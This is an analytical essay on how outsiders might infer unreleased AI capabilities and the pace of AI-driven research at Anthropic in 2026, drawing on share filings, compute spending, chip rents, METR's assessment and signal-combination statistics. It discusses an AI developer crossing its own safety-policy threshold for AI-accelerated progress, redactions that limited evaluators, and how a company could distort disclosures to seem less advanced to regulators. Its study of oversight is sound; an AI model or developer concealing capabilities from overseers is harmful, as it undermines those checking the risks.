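| Second quarter | $11.6 billion | $5.6 billion | $2.06 |
| Third quarter | $17.0 billion | Nearly $10 billion | About $1.70 |

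In the third quarter, Anthropic's compute costs rose by more than 70%, while its revenue rose by only 47%. Had compute costs grown in line with revenue, they would have been about $8.2 billion, some $1.7 billion less than Anthropic actually spent. An outsider looking for a secret project might think the extra money paid for one.

Anthropic gave a more mundane explanation. It had bought $5.0 billion of compute at short notice, which cost "significantly more" than compute under its long contracts. It did not disclose the premium, but if it was 50%, Anthropic paid about $1.7 billion extra for the same chips, which would explain the gap without any additional research. Treating higher spending as more compute is like dividing sales by the wrong price index, except that here the unknown price is that of an input. Anthropic also went from an operating profit of $974 million to a loss of $567 million,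 partly because of $2.0 billion in charges for a scheme that matches donations. Somebody who knew only about the loss could have wrongly attributed it to a training run.

Revenue rose about twelvefold between the third quarters of 2025 and 2026. If compute spending kept to its recent pace of about fourfold a year, sales grew three times as much as the main input. EconoTimes reports that revenue per employee also passed $6.6 million, up from $1.4 million in an earlier year. These would be enormous productivity residuals, but they mostly concern products. Customers were buying better public models, and a growing share of the chips may have been serving those customers. Rijo gives Anthropic's net revenue retention as about 900%, meaning existing customers spent around nine times as much as a year before. Either a secret research model or an ordinary one could have helped build what they bought.

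Research spending has the same weakness, although it seems to be the most relevant line in the accounts. Accountants record the cost of research whether the resulting model goes on sale, stays inside the company or fails.

The largest number in the filings is Anthropic's commitment to about $895.4 billion of future purchases and leases, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. Earlier counts, based on the October version, were lower: Forlini counted $542 billion to $567 billion, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, counted roughly $800 billion. Much of the difference between their totals probably comes from which contracts they included, since adding the SpaceX deals and $125.2 billion of data-centre leases to Forlini's total brings it to about $800 billion.

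These contracts run for between one and twenty years. If the $895.4 billion were spread evenly over twenty years, it would be about $45 billion a year, not much more than the nearly $40 billion a year that Anthropic was already spending. The real schedule is surely less even, because the SpaceX contracts end in 2029. The commitments are good evidence that Anthropic expects to need far more compute soon, because it will owe the money even if it is wrong. But a company that expected only to have very many customers would have signed the same contracts.

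### A threshold in the risk factors

The most direct evidence about Anthropic's unreleased models was in the filing's section on risks. The company's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI", which the company reaches when AI doubles the pace at which its models improve. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) tracks the wording across three versions of the filing.

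On 26 October Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November it added that this had already happened, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, based on internal estimates and what it expected of future models. On 9 November, in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, it wrote that its newest released model did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. By 10 November it had "made a determination that we have met this threshold", based on its overall rate of progress and on future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

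Both statements can be true, and together they suggest that Anthropic's managers were relying on something the public had not seen, which could have been an unreleased model, a forecast or both. Faster progress does not by itself mean there is a capability gap, and Anthropic did not say which future models it meant, how much acceleration it expected or when.

Zinner found no separate announcement of the determination on Anthropic's news or policy pages, so investors got the news before readers of the company's safety publications did. The law gives a company strong reasons to be more forthcoming in a registration statement than elsewhere. Under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, people who bought the shares can sue if the statement contained an important falsehood or was misleading because it left out a fact. They don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them, and the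 company can be liable even if it was careful. Someone who sues over a misleading blog post generally has to prove intent or recklessness.

In Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company and some of its shareholders offered 825 million shares. If a falsehood in the filing caused the price to fall $10 below what buyers had paid in the offering, the damages on those shares could reach $8.25 billion. This liability gives the company a strong reason to be truthful, but it does not turn the filing's claims about AI into audited facts. The cover carries the standard notice that no regulator has judged the document's accuracy, and a forecast is hard to prove false unless the company never believed it or concealed facts that undermined it.

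Liability also pushes companies to warn of too much. Investors may sue over a danger the company failed to mention, but nobody sues over a warning that proved unnecessary. If omitting a real risk would cost $8 billion and mentioning it would put off investors worth $20 million to the company, its lawyers should include any risk with a probability above 0.25%. A risk factor that says something "may" happen can therefore describe a very unlikely event.

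That reasoning applies less well to a change from "may" to "have". American courts have allowed investors to sue companies that presented a risk as hypothetical after it had materialised, so a company has to update its wording when its circumstances change. This may be why Anthropic added on 2 November that it had failed to notice past accelerations. Outsiders can learn more from the differences between successive versions than from any one version, because the lawyers' general caution affects them all.

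Anthropic also had a commercial reason to mention the acceleration. Mowshowitz reads the S-1 as presenting AI that improves AI as the core of the business plan, without which the company would lose to its rivals, so a warning that this is happening faster than expected also promotes the company to investors. Inventing the determination would still have been a serious legal risk, but if the evidence was finely balanced, both Anthropic's lawyers and its bankers may have been content for it to report an acceleration.

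### What share prices can add

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, so outsiders can now try Alchian's method on an AI company. The News International's *Anthropic's stock market debut overshadowed by AI's claim to solve maths mystery* (2026) reports that Alpöge announced the proof of the Riemann hypothesis the day after the shares began trading. The work had ended on 16 November, so some people at Anthropic knew about the proof on the first day of trading, before the public did, which makes this an unusually clean test of the method.

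The shares closed that day at just over $97, 17% above the offering price of $83, according to *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026). New American shares have gained nearly a fifth on their first day on average since 1980, because banks tend to price them low, so the rise need not point to a leak. After the announcement the shares fell, and *Anthropic Stock Slumps Below IPO Price* (Tangermann, 2026) reports a low of $76 on 24 November. If we read the fall as Alchian read the price of Lithium Corporation, it would mean that the proof was bad news for Anthropic's models. But investors had other worries. American share indexes were at seven-month lows on the day of the listing, and analysts talked about overpricing and a possible slowdown in data-centre construction.

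Economists normally deal with such distractions by subtracting the movement explained by the whole market and checking whether the remainder is unusually large for that share. A company that has traded for four days has no usual range yet, and its range may turn out to be wide. If Anthropic's shares move by 4% on an ordinary day for reasons unrelated to the wider market, news has to move them by about 8% to stand out. At the $1.8 trillion valuation reported by The News International, that is $144 billion, so a hidden model would have to be worth a great deal to investors before its discovery showed clearly in the price.

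Google is an even harder case. Its parent company earns so much from advertising and other businesses that a better internal model might barely move its share price. Newhard excluded DuPont for the same reason. OpenAI has no publicly traded shares.

Alchian studied the shares of a supplier, not the bomb's maker, and they were informative because only one of the possible designs needed much lithium. Broadcom's shares rose 3% on the day Anthropic's S-1 revealed that the chipmaker might provide up to $42 billion in financing, but that was a reaction to published news. A large order for chips also doesn't distinguish between designs as an order for lithium did, because public and secret models run on the same hardware. The method would work better if some new kind of model needed a component that the others did not, made by a small company with traded shares.

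### The price of an hour on a chip

The rent for AI chips reacts to demand more directly than share prices do. Todd argues in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, written in spring 2026, that this rent should move towards the value of the work an AI can do on the chip. An H100 then rented for about $2 an hour and could, Todd estimated, run about ten AI workers at the level of GPT-5. An American office worker costs around $50 an hour. If AI became good enough to replace that worker, companies would bid the rent up a long way.

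Rents had usually fallen by about 30% a year as newer chips became available, but in the four months before Todd wrote they had risen by 30%. The usual decline would have lowered them by about 11% over that time, so they were roughly 46% above trend. A company with a secret model that made each chip more productive would have a reason to pay higher rents. But Todd also had an explanation based on public information, which was the popularity of Anthropic's tools Claude Code and Cowork. These let customers buy coding work for 30 cents that would cost $30 from a person.

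Rents depend on demand from everyone who wants chips, so they cannot show which company has the better model or whether that model is hidden. The premium one company pays over the usual rent reveals more. Anthropic's $5.0 billion of expensive short-term compute shows that it badly wanted more chips that quarter and would not wait for cheaper ones. Its sales rose 47% in three months, so it may just have been trying to keep up with its customers. If sales had been flat, research would be the obvious reason.

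## How close did outsiders come when an evaluator looked inside?

Outsiders seldom get to check their estimates against a company's own data. They had a chance in November 2026, when METR published its assessment of Anthropic after eleven weeks with the company's internal records. METR mainly estimated the acceleration factor, which several outsiders had already tried to work out from public evidence. Outsiders need this factor to convert a release lag into a capability gap.

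### What the public evidence suggested

In April 2026, Epoch AI looked for an acceleration in AI progress on four measures: its own index, METR's time horizons, a set of mathematics benchmarks, and WeirdML. It fitted eight kinds of curve to the earlier models, from a straight line to one that reaches infinity at a finite date, and checked how well each predicted the later ones. On three of the four measures, the best fit was a pair of lines, one for models that reason at length before they answer and one for all the others, with the reasoning models improving two to three times as fast. WeirdML showed no acceleration, possibly because it gives models only five attempts and no outside tools.

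That result has a different baseline from METR's later figure of about two, though the two sound similar. The speed-up Epoch AI found began in 2024, when companies introduced reasoning models. METR compared progress since October 2025 with progress from March 2024 to October 2025, and much of that earlier period already included the faster trend. Epoch AI also found that several other curves did about as well, and it did not settle on a rate.

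The first sign of a newer acceleration was Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's system card for the model, also from April, plotted Claude models' scores on the AECI, the company's own version of the ECI. Earlier models lay close to a straight line, and Mythos Preview was well above it. The AECI uses internal benchmarks as well as public ones, so its scores are not directly comparable with Epoch AI's.

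The estimated speedup depended on where an analyst placed the bend in the trend line. With the bend at Claude Opus 4.5, from late 2025, growth rose from 15.5 points a year to 28.8, a factor of 1.86. With the bend at Opus 4.6, from February 2026, it rose from 15.7 to 67.4, a factor of 4.28. After the later bend, there is little to fit except the jump to Mythos Preview. Opus 4.7, which Anthropic announced nine days after Mythos Preview, was back on the old trend, so the jump could have been a one-off. Anthropic did not credit AI for the jump, and said the gains it could identify were "confidently attributable to human research, not AI assistance".

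Todd reviewed these signals that spring and concluded that it was too early to tell. On Anthropic's index, Mythos Preview represented about six months of progress in two months, a threefold speed-up. Todd noted that the speed-up would be only twofold if full release took another month. Other people converted the score to Epoch AI's scale and found the model roughly on trend. Todd thought the most likely explanations were chance, catching up with competitors, or an unusually large training run that Anthropic could not keep repeating.

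Revenue was no clearer. By Todd's count, the combined revenue of the leading companies (without Google's Gemini) grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised rate of eightfold in early 2026. But Anthropic was growing about tenfold a year and OpenAI three- to fourfold, so the combined rate would have risen as Anthropic's share grew, even if neither company had sped up. For example, if OpenAI started with 90 units of revenue and grew 3.5-fold a year, while Anthropic started with 10 and grew tenfold, their combined revenue would grow 4.2-fold in the first year and 5.1-fold in the second.

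Other outsiders based their estimates on how much AI was helping researchers. Todd adopted the low estimate of labour uplift from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, which implies that overall progress sped up by a factor of only about 1.2. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

In July, METR researcher Kwa (2026) used the same kind of reasoning and got a higher estimate. Kwa started from Anthropic's published eightfold rise in code per person and assumed that each line was as useful and concise as before. Every economic model Kwa tried then gave an uplift above 2 from coding agents alone. By Redwood Research's formula, an uplift of 2 makes overall progress about 1.3 times as fast. Others at METR disagreed with Kwa's assumptions and conclusion.

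### What METR found

A METR team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the team held about fifteen interviews and examined data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use its models for free for the work.

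According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the team saw benchmark scores for unreleased models but did not ask to try the models. The team dated each model from the day most Anthropic employees could use it. This puts a model that Anthropic never released on the same timeline as the ones it sold, and keeps changes in the release lag from distorting the trend.

METR estimated that the AECI scores of Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models or the assumptions behind the index. When METR varied its analysis choices, such as how it assumed task difficulty to be distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fit the data about equally well.

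Adding models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR offers two explanations. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, in which case 1.9 probably overstates the acceleration. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, in which case 1.4 probably understates it.

Todd had heard that Anthropic anchored the index's scale to the wrong version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which made its scores too high. This error would not change the ratio between the two growth rates, because shifting or stretching the whole scale changes both rates in the same proportion.

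Most of the team judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, though a factor of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. They based this on the AECI and other internal evidence.

They were less sure about the cause. METR thought other factors played a large part in late 2025, but that by October 2026 AI accounted for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%. *Better Models, Better Tools, or a Positive Feedback Loop?* (Zinner, 2026) quotes interview notes in which a researcher describes experiments that people used to skip because each idea took a day or two to implement. With Mythos Preview, implementing one took almost no time. Another researcher said colleagues could "spam 10 ideas" at an internal system of agents and see which ones worked.

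One interviewee at Anthropic thought hiring, rather than AI, was probably the biggest reason for the faster progress. METR also found that AI could not yet make very significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, although researchers saw signs that this might come soon. The 80% figure, which METR offers as a subjective guess, therefore mostly reflects people getting more done with AI.

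### What the unreleased models added

Mowshowitz points out that someone who looked only at public models could reasonably have argued that Mythos Preview was a one-time improvement and that the pace of progress had not otherwise changed. The newest internal models made that argument much harder to defend.

To see why, suppose models used to improve by 15 points a year. In one scenario, they jump by 7 points sometime in the first six months and otherwise improve at the old pace. In another, they don't jump, but the pace doubles to 30 points a year.

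| Months since the change began | Total gain with a jump of 7 points | Total gain with a doubled pace | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 14.5 | 15 | 0.5 |
| 9 | 18.3 | 22.5 | 4.3 |
| 12 | 22 | 30 | 8 |

The two scenarios are almost impossible to tell apart after six months, but they differ by 8 points after a year. At one year, an outsider who sees every model three months late has evidence only up to month nine, when the difference is about half as large. The latest models are the most useful for distinguishing a jump from a change of pace, but they are also the ones a company is most likely to have kept unreleased.

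At Anthropic, the estimate changed only a little. Mowshowitz reports that the system card for a Claude Haiku model put the acceleration at about 1.7, and adding more recent internal models raised it to about 1.9. METR saw a larger change in the explanation. Zinner quotes it as saying that the new scores "make a permanent slope change look more plausible than a one-time jump".

The scores could reflect both a jump and faster growth. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph with and without different groups of models. A jump at Mythos Preview followed by growth at 1.63 times the old rate also matched the data quite well. Starting the faster growth ten weeks later, to give staff time to learn to use the model, raised the factor to 1.69. Because the scores have wide error bars and the graph includes so few recent models, several explanations can fit the data.

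The graph also gives a little evidence about the capability gap. Two of the unreleased models share their dates with public ones, and dprkay suspects each pair is two versions of the same underlying model. The scores within each pair differ by only 1.6 to 1.7 points, or about three weeks of progress at the recent pace of 29 points a year. A release lag can matter far more, since the fifteen weeks that customers waited for a model comparable to Mythos Preview amounts to about 8 points at that pace.

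Outsiders may not have needed unreleased models to notice that something had changed at Anthropic. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist argued in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* in November 2026 that the late-2025 break is visible in the ordinary ECI, using only public models. OpenAI's models show a similar doubling of pace in 2024, when AI agents were too weak to have caused it. The usual explanation is large-scale training in reasoning. Perhaps Anthropic was getting the same benefit a year later.

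This is a good objection to treating the break itself as proof that AI had begun to speed up research, and it fits METR's view that other factors mattered in late 2025. A new training method could double the pace once, while AI that keeps getting better at research should keep increasing it. METR saw no clear sign in the AECI that the pace was still increasing. It wrote that other evidence, which Anthropic had redacted, made a continuing increase more plausible.

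### Anthropic's two accounts in August

METR could also compare Anthropic's public statements with its private writing. Anthropic published a risk report on 14 August covering the period to 15 July, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. In it, the company disclosed an internal model, Model 2, that it had no plans to release. It also said that AI was making its research significantly faster but that it did not think AI had doubled the pace, as Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported that day.

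The private report was less definite. Brinsa describes a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely to be too high than too low. But Anthropic added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

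The public statement was consistent with the central estimate, but also with a factor of 1.2. Outsiders who already believed in a small speed-up, as Greenblatt and Todd did, therefore had no reason to change their view. They would have had to reconsider if they had known about the 1.97 figure.

The difference mattered because of the threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. Cotra explains that the policy compares the current pace with the fastest sustained progress before AI was contributing much to the research, and that AI must plausibly be the cause of any speedup. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of a catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but thought those models had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

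In its spring review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) had raised a related objection, that the argument overlooked the possibility of a large speed-up before AI could fully automate research. In METR's judgment, something like that had happened by October.

Later in the autumn, the figures Anthropic published moved closer to the private ones. Its late-September system card for Claude Opus 5.5 put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more. On 6 November Cotra, who had seen only the redacted assessment, concluded from it and the safety policy that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Earlier that week, Anthropic had told investors only that it might soon meet the threshold.

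### What readers could not check

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. METR says that the company removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, to protect "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its main conclusions and say where a redaction mattered. Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check and said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

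METR could not describe some of what it saw, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. The estimates would have been particularly useful to outsiders who calculate a residual from public data, since they could have compared the two. METR had also planned to check how Anthropic divides its compute between safety and capabilities work, but Anthropic dropped that part midway, before METR reached a conclusion. The check might have helped outsiders who use chips and spending to estimate how much compute goes into research.

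Publishing the redacted evidence would not have settled everything. METR writes that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about how to combine it.

Readers also have to trust METR's judgment, and METR disclosed two reasons for caution. One team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR also acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. That risk might tempt an evaluator to be lenient, although METR's criticism of the August report suggests that it was not very lenient with this company.

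The finding is also narrower than most people probably heard. AP (2026) summarised it as Anthropic developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier, but METR's figure covers only tasks with clear instructions and gradable answers. Even on those tasks, scores on Anthropic's benchmarks are approaching the maximum, and a benchmark can't show how much better the newest model is when every model scores near 100%.

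Progress on less tidy work may have been slower. Naam found that between June and October, the length of real internal tasks that OpenAI's models could complete grew much more slowly than benchmark extrapolations predicted. This is a reason not to apply METR's factor of two to research as a whole, though it doesn't contradict METR, because the data come from another company.

The factor also doesn't carry over to other companies. If nostalgebraist is right, OpenAI and Anthropic each doubled their pace, about a year apart. Someone who had inspected OpenAI in 2024 and applied the result to Anthropic would have been wrong for most of the following year.

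### How far off the estimates were

| Estimate | Date | Acceleration factor |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's AECI trend, depending on where the line bends | April 2026 | 1.86 to 4.28 |
| Todd, from labour uplift | Spring 2026 | About 1.2 |
| Greenblatt's forecast | For 2026 | 1.15 to 1.3 |
| Kwa's minimum uplift, converted with Redwood Research's formula | July 2026 | About 1.3 or more |
| Anthropic's Opus 5.5 system card | September 2026 | At least 1.5 |
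| METR, AECI trend | November 2026 | 1.9 |
| METR, overall judgment | November 2026 | About 2 (1.3 to 3 unsurprising) |

Greenblatt and Todd were estimating the effect of AI alone, so their estimates should be compared only with the part of METR's factor that is due to AI. If progress doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI alone accounts for a factor of 1.8. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues interpret the same findings as a factor of 1.7. By these estimates, Greenblatt's forecast of 15 to 30% extra speed was about a fifth to two fifths of the actual extra speed due to AI.

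An error of that size carries over to the estimate of the capability gap. Suppose an outsider knew that customers would wait three and a half months for a model as good as Mythos Preview, and that the old pace was 15.5 points a year. The gap would be 5.4 points with a factor of 1.2 and 9 points with a factor of 2. If the outsider assumed 1.2 and the true factor was 2, they would underestimate the gap by 40% despite knowing the lag exactly.

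Forecasters said they had expected less acceleration. Davidson (2026) wrote in *Updates from METR report* that AI was already speeding up research much more than expected, and was also improving faster. Mowshowitz notes that METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration either. People who reasoned from labour uplift had good reason to distrust the staff's estimates, since METR's earlier experiment had shown how badly developers can misjudge the help they get from AI, but they probably discounted those estimates too much.

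Some of the apparent error may be due to timing. Todd was writing about the spring and METR about October, by which time Anthropic had several newer models. dprkay guesses that the acceleration was about 1.5 for much of 2026 and reached 2 only recently. Todd may also have been right that AI had not caused the jump to Mythos Preview, since Anthropic said the same and METR did not attribute the first months of the acceleration mainly to AI.

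The lower of Anthropic's two April slopes, 28.8 points a year, turned out to be almost identical to the pace in METR's graph. An outsider who had simply extended that line would have made a better estimate than one who reasoned carefully about productivity. But nothing in the April data favored 28.8 over 67.4, and an outsider who had chosen 67.4 would have expected more than twice the progress that followed. The agreement is also less impressive because the slope and METR's pace both come from scores that Anthropic supplied, so an error in how the company tests its models could affect both.

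METR's range is too wide to rule out even Greenblatt's forecast. If the true acceleration was a factor of 1.3, and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI contributed a factor of 1.24, which is within his forecast. A measurement used to check an estimate is normally much more precise than the estimate, but METR's was less precise.

We could learn little about a method from a single comparison, even if METR's figure were exact. Suppose a forecaster gives ranges that are meant to contain the true value 90% of the time, and we think it equally likely that they do or that they contain it only 50% of the time. One success raises the probability that the forecaster is as reliable as claimed from 50% to 64% (0.9 / 1.4), while one failure lowers it to 17% (0.1 / 0.6). A failure is quite informative, but it doesn't show whether the next estimate will be too high or too low. Several failures aren't independent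 evidence if one forecaster relied on another, as Todd did on Greenblatt.

Anthropic was also unusually easy to study from outside. It had published AECI graphs, staff surveys and code counts, and nearly every outside estimate of its acceleration used at least one of them. To study a company that published nothing similar, outsiders would have to rely on job adverts, chips and accounts. METR's assessment did not test how well those work.

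## How should the signals be combined, and how can a company distort them?

An outsider studying a company that no evaluator has visited may have several weak signals, such as a change in its hiring, some unexplained chips and a published proof. Statisticians combine evidence like this by assuming that one hidden quantity, which they call a latent variable, affects everything they can observe. Each signal then follows

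signal i = aᵢ × C + eᵢ,

where C is the hidden quantity (here the capability gap), aᵢ is the signal's loading, or how far it moves when the gap grows by one point, and eᵢ is everything else that affects the signal.

A signal with a loading of zero is useless, and so is one whose loading might be positive or negative. The number of researchers at a company has the second problem, because better AI can lead the company to hire more of them or fewer.

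### Weighting the evidence

Dividing a signal by its loading gives an estimate xᵢ of the gap, with a standard error σᵢ. If the errors are independent, the best combined estimate weights each one by its precision, 1/σᵢ²:

C ≈ Σ(xᵢ/σᵢ²) / Σ(1/σᵢ²).

Suppose benchmarks suggest a gap of 8 points with a standard error of 4, and job adverts suggest 20 points with a standard error of 10. The benchmarks get about six times the weight of the adverts. The combined estimate is 9.7 points with a standard error of 3.7, only slightly below the standard error from the benchmarks alone.

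The estimate also becomes less certain over time. If the gap typically drifts by 3 points a month in either direction, the standard error grows from 3.7 to 6.4 after three months without new evidence. When the company releases its best model, most of the older evidence becomes irrelevant.

Economists have used this approach for countries with unreliable statistics. *Measuring Economic Growth from Outer Space*, published in 2012, combines official growth figures with satellite measurements of light at night. Between 1992 and 2008, South Korea's economy grew by 119% and its average brightness by 72%, while North Korea's brightness fell by 7%. Lights are less reliable in a crisis. When Indonesia's economy shrank by 13% in 1998, its brightness fell by only 6%. The lights add very little for countries with good statistics, but for those with the worst statistics, the best estimate gives lights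 and official figures roughly equal weight.

The data alone could not determine those weights. The economists' model had four unknowns, but they could observe only three quantities: how much official growth varied, how much the growth in light varied, and how closely the two moved together. They therefore had to assume how accurate the best national statistics were. Outsiders studying AI companies have no group of companies with trustworthy figures to start from. METR's assessment of Anthropic is one imprecise reference point.

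### When five signals are worth one and a half

The weighting formula fails when the errors have a common cause. Suppose that n signals are equally noisy, each with an error variance of σ², and that the errors of any two have a correlation of ρ. The variance of their average is

σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n.

With five signals and a correlation of 0.6, this is 0.68σ², about what 1.5 independent signals would give. Twenty such signals would be equivalent to 1.6 independent ones, and adding more could never raise that above 1/ρ, or about 1.7, because averaging does not reduce the error they share. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, worked out such limits for more general cases and called them "remarkably low".

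Estimates of hidden AI capabilities can share errors when they rely on the same source. Many articles about Q* in 2023 relayed the same Reuters story, so ten of them provided little more evidence than one. In spring 2026, two sides disagreed about whether Claude Mythos Preview was ahead of the trend, but both used the same scores from Anthropic, as a reader of Todd's review pointed out. If Anthropic had measured the model badly, both would have been wrong.

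An investment boom can have the same effect, because it raises hiring, chip orders, pay and share prices together, regardless of what models a company is hiding. According to *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post, time horizons, effective compute and AI companies' revenue have all been growing about tenfold a year. The post considers coincidence the more likely explanation. But if growing compute is driving the other two, an outsider who treats them as three independent signs of progress will overestimate the strength of the evidence.

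*Combining Overlapping Information* (Clemen, 1987) studies how to combine the opinions of experts who share information. Suppose two analysts each average four equally good measurements, three of which they share. Averaging their conclusions gives only 14% more precision than using one analyst's conclusion. Averaging the five distinct measurements gives 25% more, so asking the analysts for their data is better than asking for their conclusions.

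It also helps to look for evidence whose errors have a different cause, even if it is noisier. Adding a sixth signal of the same kind to the five above reduces the variance of the combined estimate only from 0.68σ² to 0.67σ², while adding an independent signal with twice the variance of any one of them reduces it to 0.51σ².

### A worked example with invented numbers

In a hypothetical example, a company's best internal model will have a release lag of one, four or eight months. Most known lags were at least three and a half months, but outsiders know about those models partly because they stayed unreleased for a while, so the known lags probably overstate the typical one. An outsider therefore starts with probabilities of 40% for one month, 40% for four and 20% for eight.

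The outsider then learns that the company has stopped recruiting experienced researchers while its competitors still hire them, and that it seems to have more compute than its customers and known training runs need. The company also publishes a proof that an unreleased model found, after public models had failed on the same problem. A company that releases its models within a month would rarely have time to publish such a proof before release, so the proof is much more likely at the longer lags.

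For each new fact, the outsider multiplies the probability of each lag by the chance of seeing that fact if that lag is correct, then rescales the results to add up to 100%.

| Evidence | Assumed chance of seeing it at 1, 4 and 8 months | Probability of 1 month | 4 months | 8 months | Average lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | | 40% | 40% | 20% | 3.6 months |
| Hiring change | 10%, 15%, 20% | 29% | 43% | 29% | 4.3 months |
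| Compute surplus | 50%, 60%, 75% | 23% | 42% | 35% | 4.7 months |
| Published proof | 5%, 15%, 20% | 8% | 44% | 48% | 5.7 months |

Only the ratios between the chances of seeing a signal at different lags matter. The hiring change is unlikely at any lag, but it is twice as likely at a lag of eight months as at a lag of one month, so seeing it doubles the odds of the longer lag relative to the shorter one.

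The starting probabilities affect the answer most. If the outsider begins with 60%, 30% and 10%, the final average is 4.9 months instead of 5.7. With 20%, 40% and 40%, it is 6.6 months. If public models could have found the proof too, the proof is not evidence about the lag, and the average stays at 4.7. The calculation also assumes that the three facts are independent once the lag is known. If a single decision to spend less on staff and more on chips caused both the hiring change and the compute surplus, the surplus adds no further evidence, and the final average is 5.4.

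With these numbers, the evidence multiplies the odds of a four-month lag relative to a one-month lag by 5.4, but the odds of an eight-month lag relative to a four-month lag by only 2.2. It is much stronger evidence that the company is holding something back than of how long it has been doing so. If no proof had appeared, the average estimated lag would have fallen only from 4.7 months to 4.5, because most companies publish no such proof, whatever their lag.

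### What a company wants outsiders to believe

The errors described so far are accidental, but a company that knows what outsiders are watching can also mislead them on purpose. It may want to seem further ahead than it is, to attract investors and recruits or to discourage rivals. In other cases it may want to seem less advanced, to attract less attention from regulators and thieves or to stay below a threshold in its own safety policy.

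A company can have both motives at once. During METR's assessment, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was calling on the industry to slow down. Chan and Huamani (2026) note in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that the public has learned about the technology and its risks mainly from AI companies.

Economists use the term cheap talk for statements that the speaker can make without effort or penalty and that the listener cannot check. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analysed what a listener can learn from such statements when the speaker knows more and wants something different. It found that the speaker reveals only a range that contains the truth, and that more information can get through when the two sides' interests are closer.

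For example, suppose the acceleration factor is equally likely to be anywhere from 1 to 3, and the company wants outsiders to believe a figure 0.2 below the truth. If it gave exact figures, outsiders would add 0.2 to each, the company would understate by more, and the figures would soon be uninformative. But it can credibly report whether the factor is above or below 2.4. Outsiders will guess 1.7, the middle of the range, if they hear "below", and 2.7 if they hear "above". When the factor is exactly 2.4, the company wants them to believe 2.2, which is equally far from both guesses, so it has no reason to lie whether the factor is above or below 2.4. If it wanted to shift their belief by 0.5 or more, even this vague report would be uninformative.

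Anthropic made a public statement of similar form in August 2026, saying it did not think AI had doubled the pace of its research. Doubling was the threshold in Anthropic's own policy, so the statement does not show that the company meant to mislead anyone.

Companies often have to address several audiences with one document. If a company wants investors to believe a higher figure and regulators a lower one, and both will read the same filing, its incentives to distort the figure partly cancel out. A public statement can then be more informative than a private statement to either audience.

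Mowshowitz thinks outsiders in 2026 gave too little weight to what people inside the AI companies said publicly. Those people had been warning that AI was advancing dangerously fast, so METR's findings should not have been a surprise. This is a fair criticism of anyone who dismissed every warning as marketing, but outsiders can't use such warnings to tell a factor of 1.5 from a factor of 2.

### Signals that cost something

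*Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) explains how an action can be more convincing than a statement. An employer cannot tell which applicants are productive, but can see how much education they have. Suppose some workers produce 1 unit and others 2, and each year of education costs the less productive workers 1 unit and the more productive ones half a unit. The employer pays 2 units to anyone with at least y* years of education and 1 unit to everyone else.

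A less productive worker will skip the education if 2 − y* is less than 1, and a more productive one will get it if 2 − y*/2 is more than 1. Both conditions hold for any y* between 1 and 2, so education separates the two groups perfectly even if it teaches them nothing. If it cost both groups the same, they would make the same choice, and the employer would learn nothing from it.

An expensive signal is not necessarily a good one. Ten billion dollars' worth of chips costs the same whether a company's model is poor or excellent, so the purchase is informative only to the extent that a company with a better model expects to earn more from the chips. A proof of a famous conjecture is a much better signal, because a company with a weak model might pay mathematicians for decades and still not get one.

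Spence also distinguished signals, which people can change, from indices, such as age, which they cannot. A safety accident on someone else's computers is close to an index.

The timing of a signal's cost also matters. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek, 2020) distinguishes costs by whether the sender pays them now or later, and whether they depend on what the sender does next. A training run that a company has already paid for is a sunk cost. Anthropic's long-term compute contracts are closer to installment costs, which the sender must pay later whatever it does. Anthropic's legal liability for a false share filing resembles a tied-hands cost, which the sender pays only if it breaks its word. A data centre that will recover its cost only if the promised model arrives is a reducible cost.

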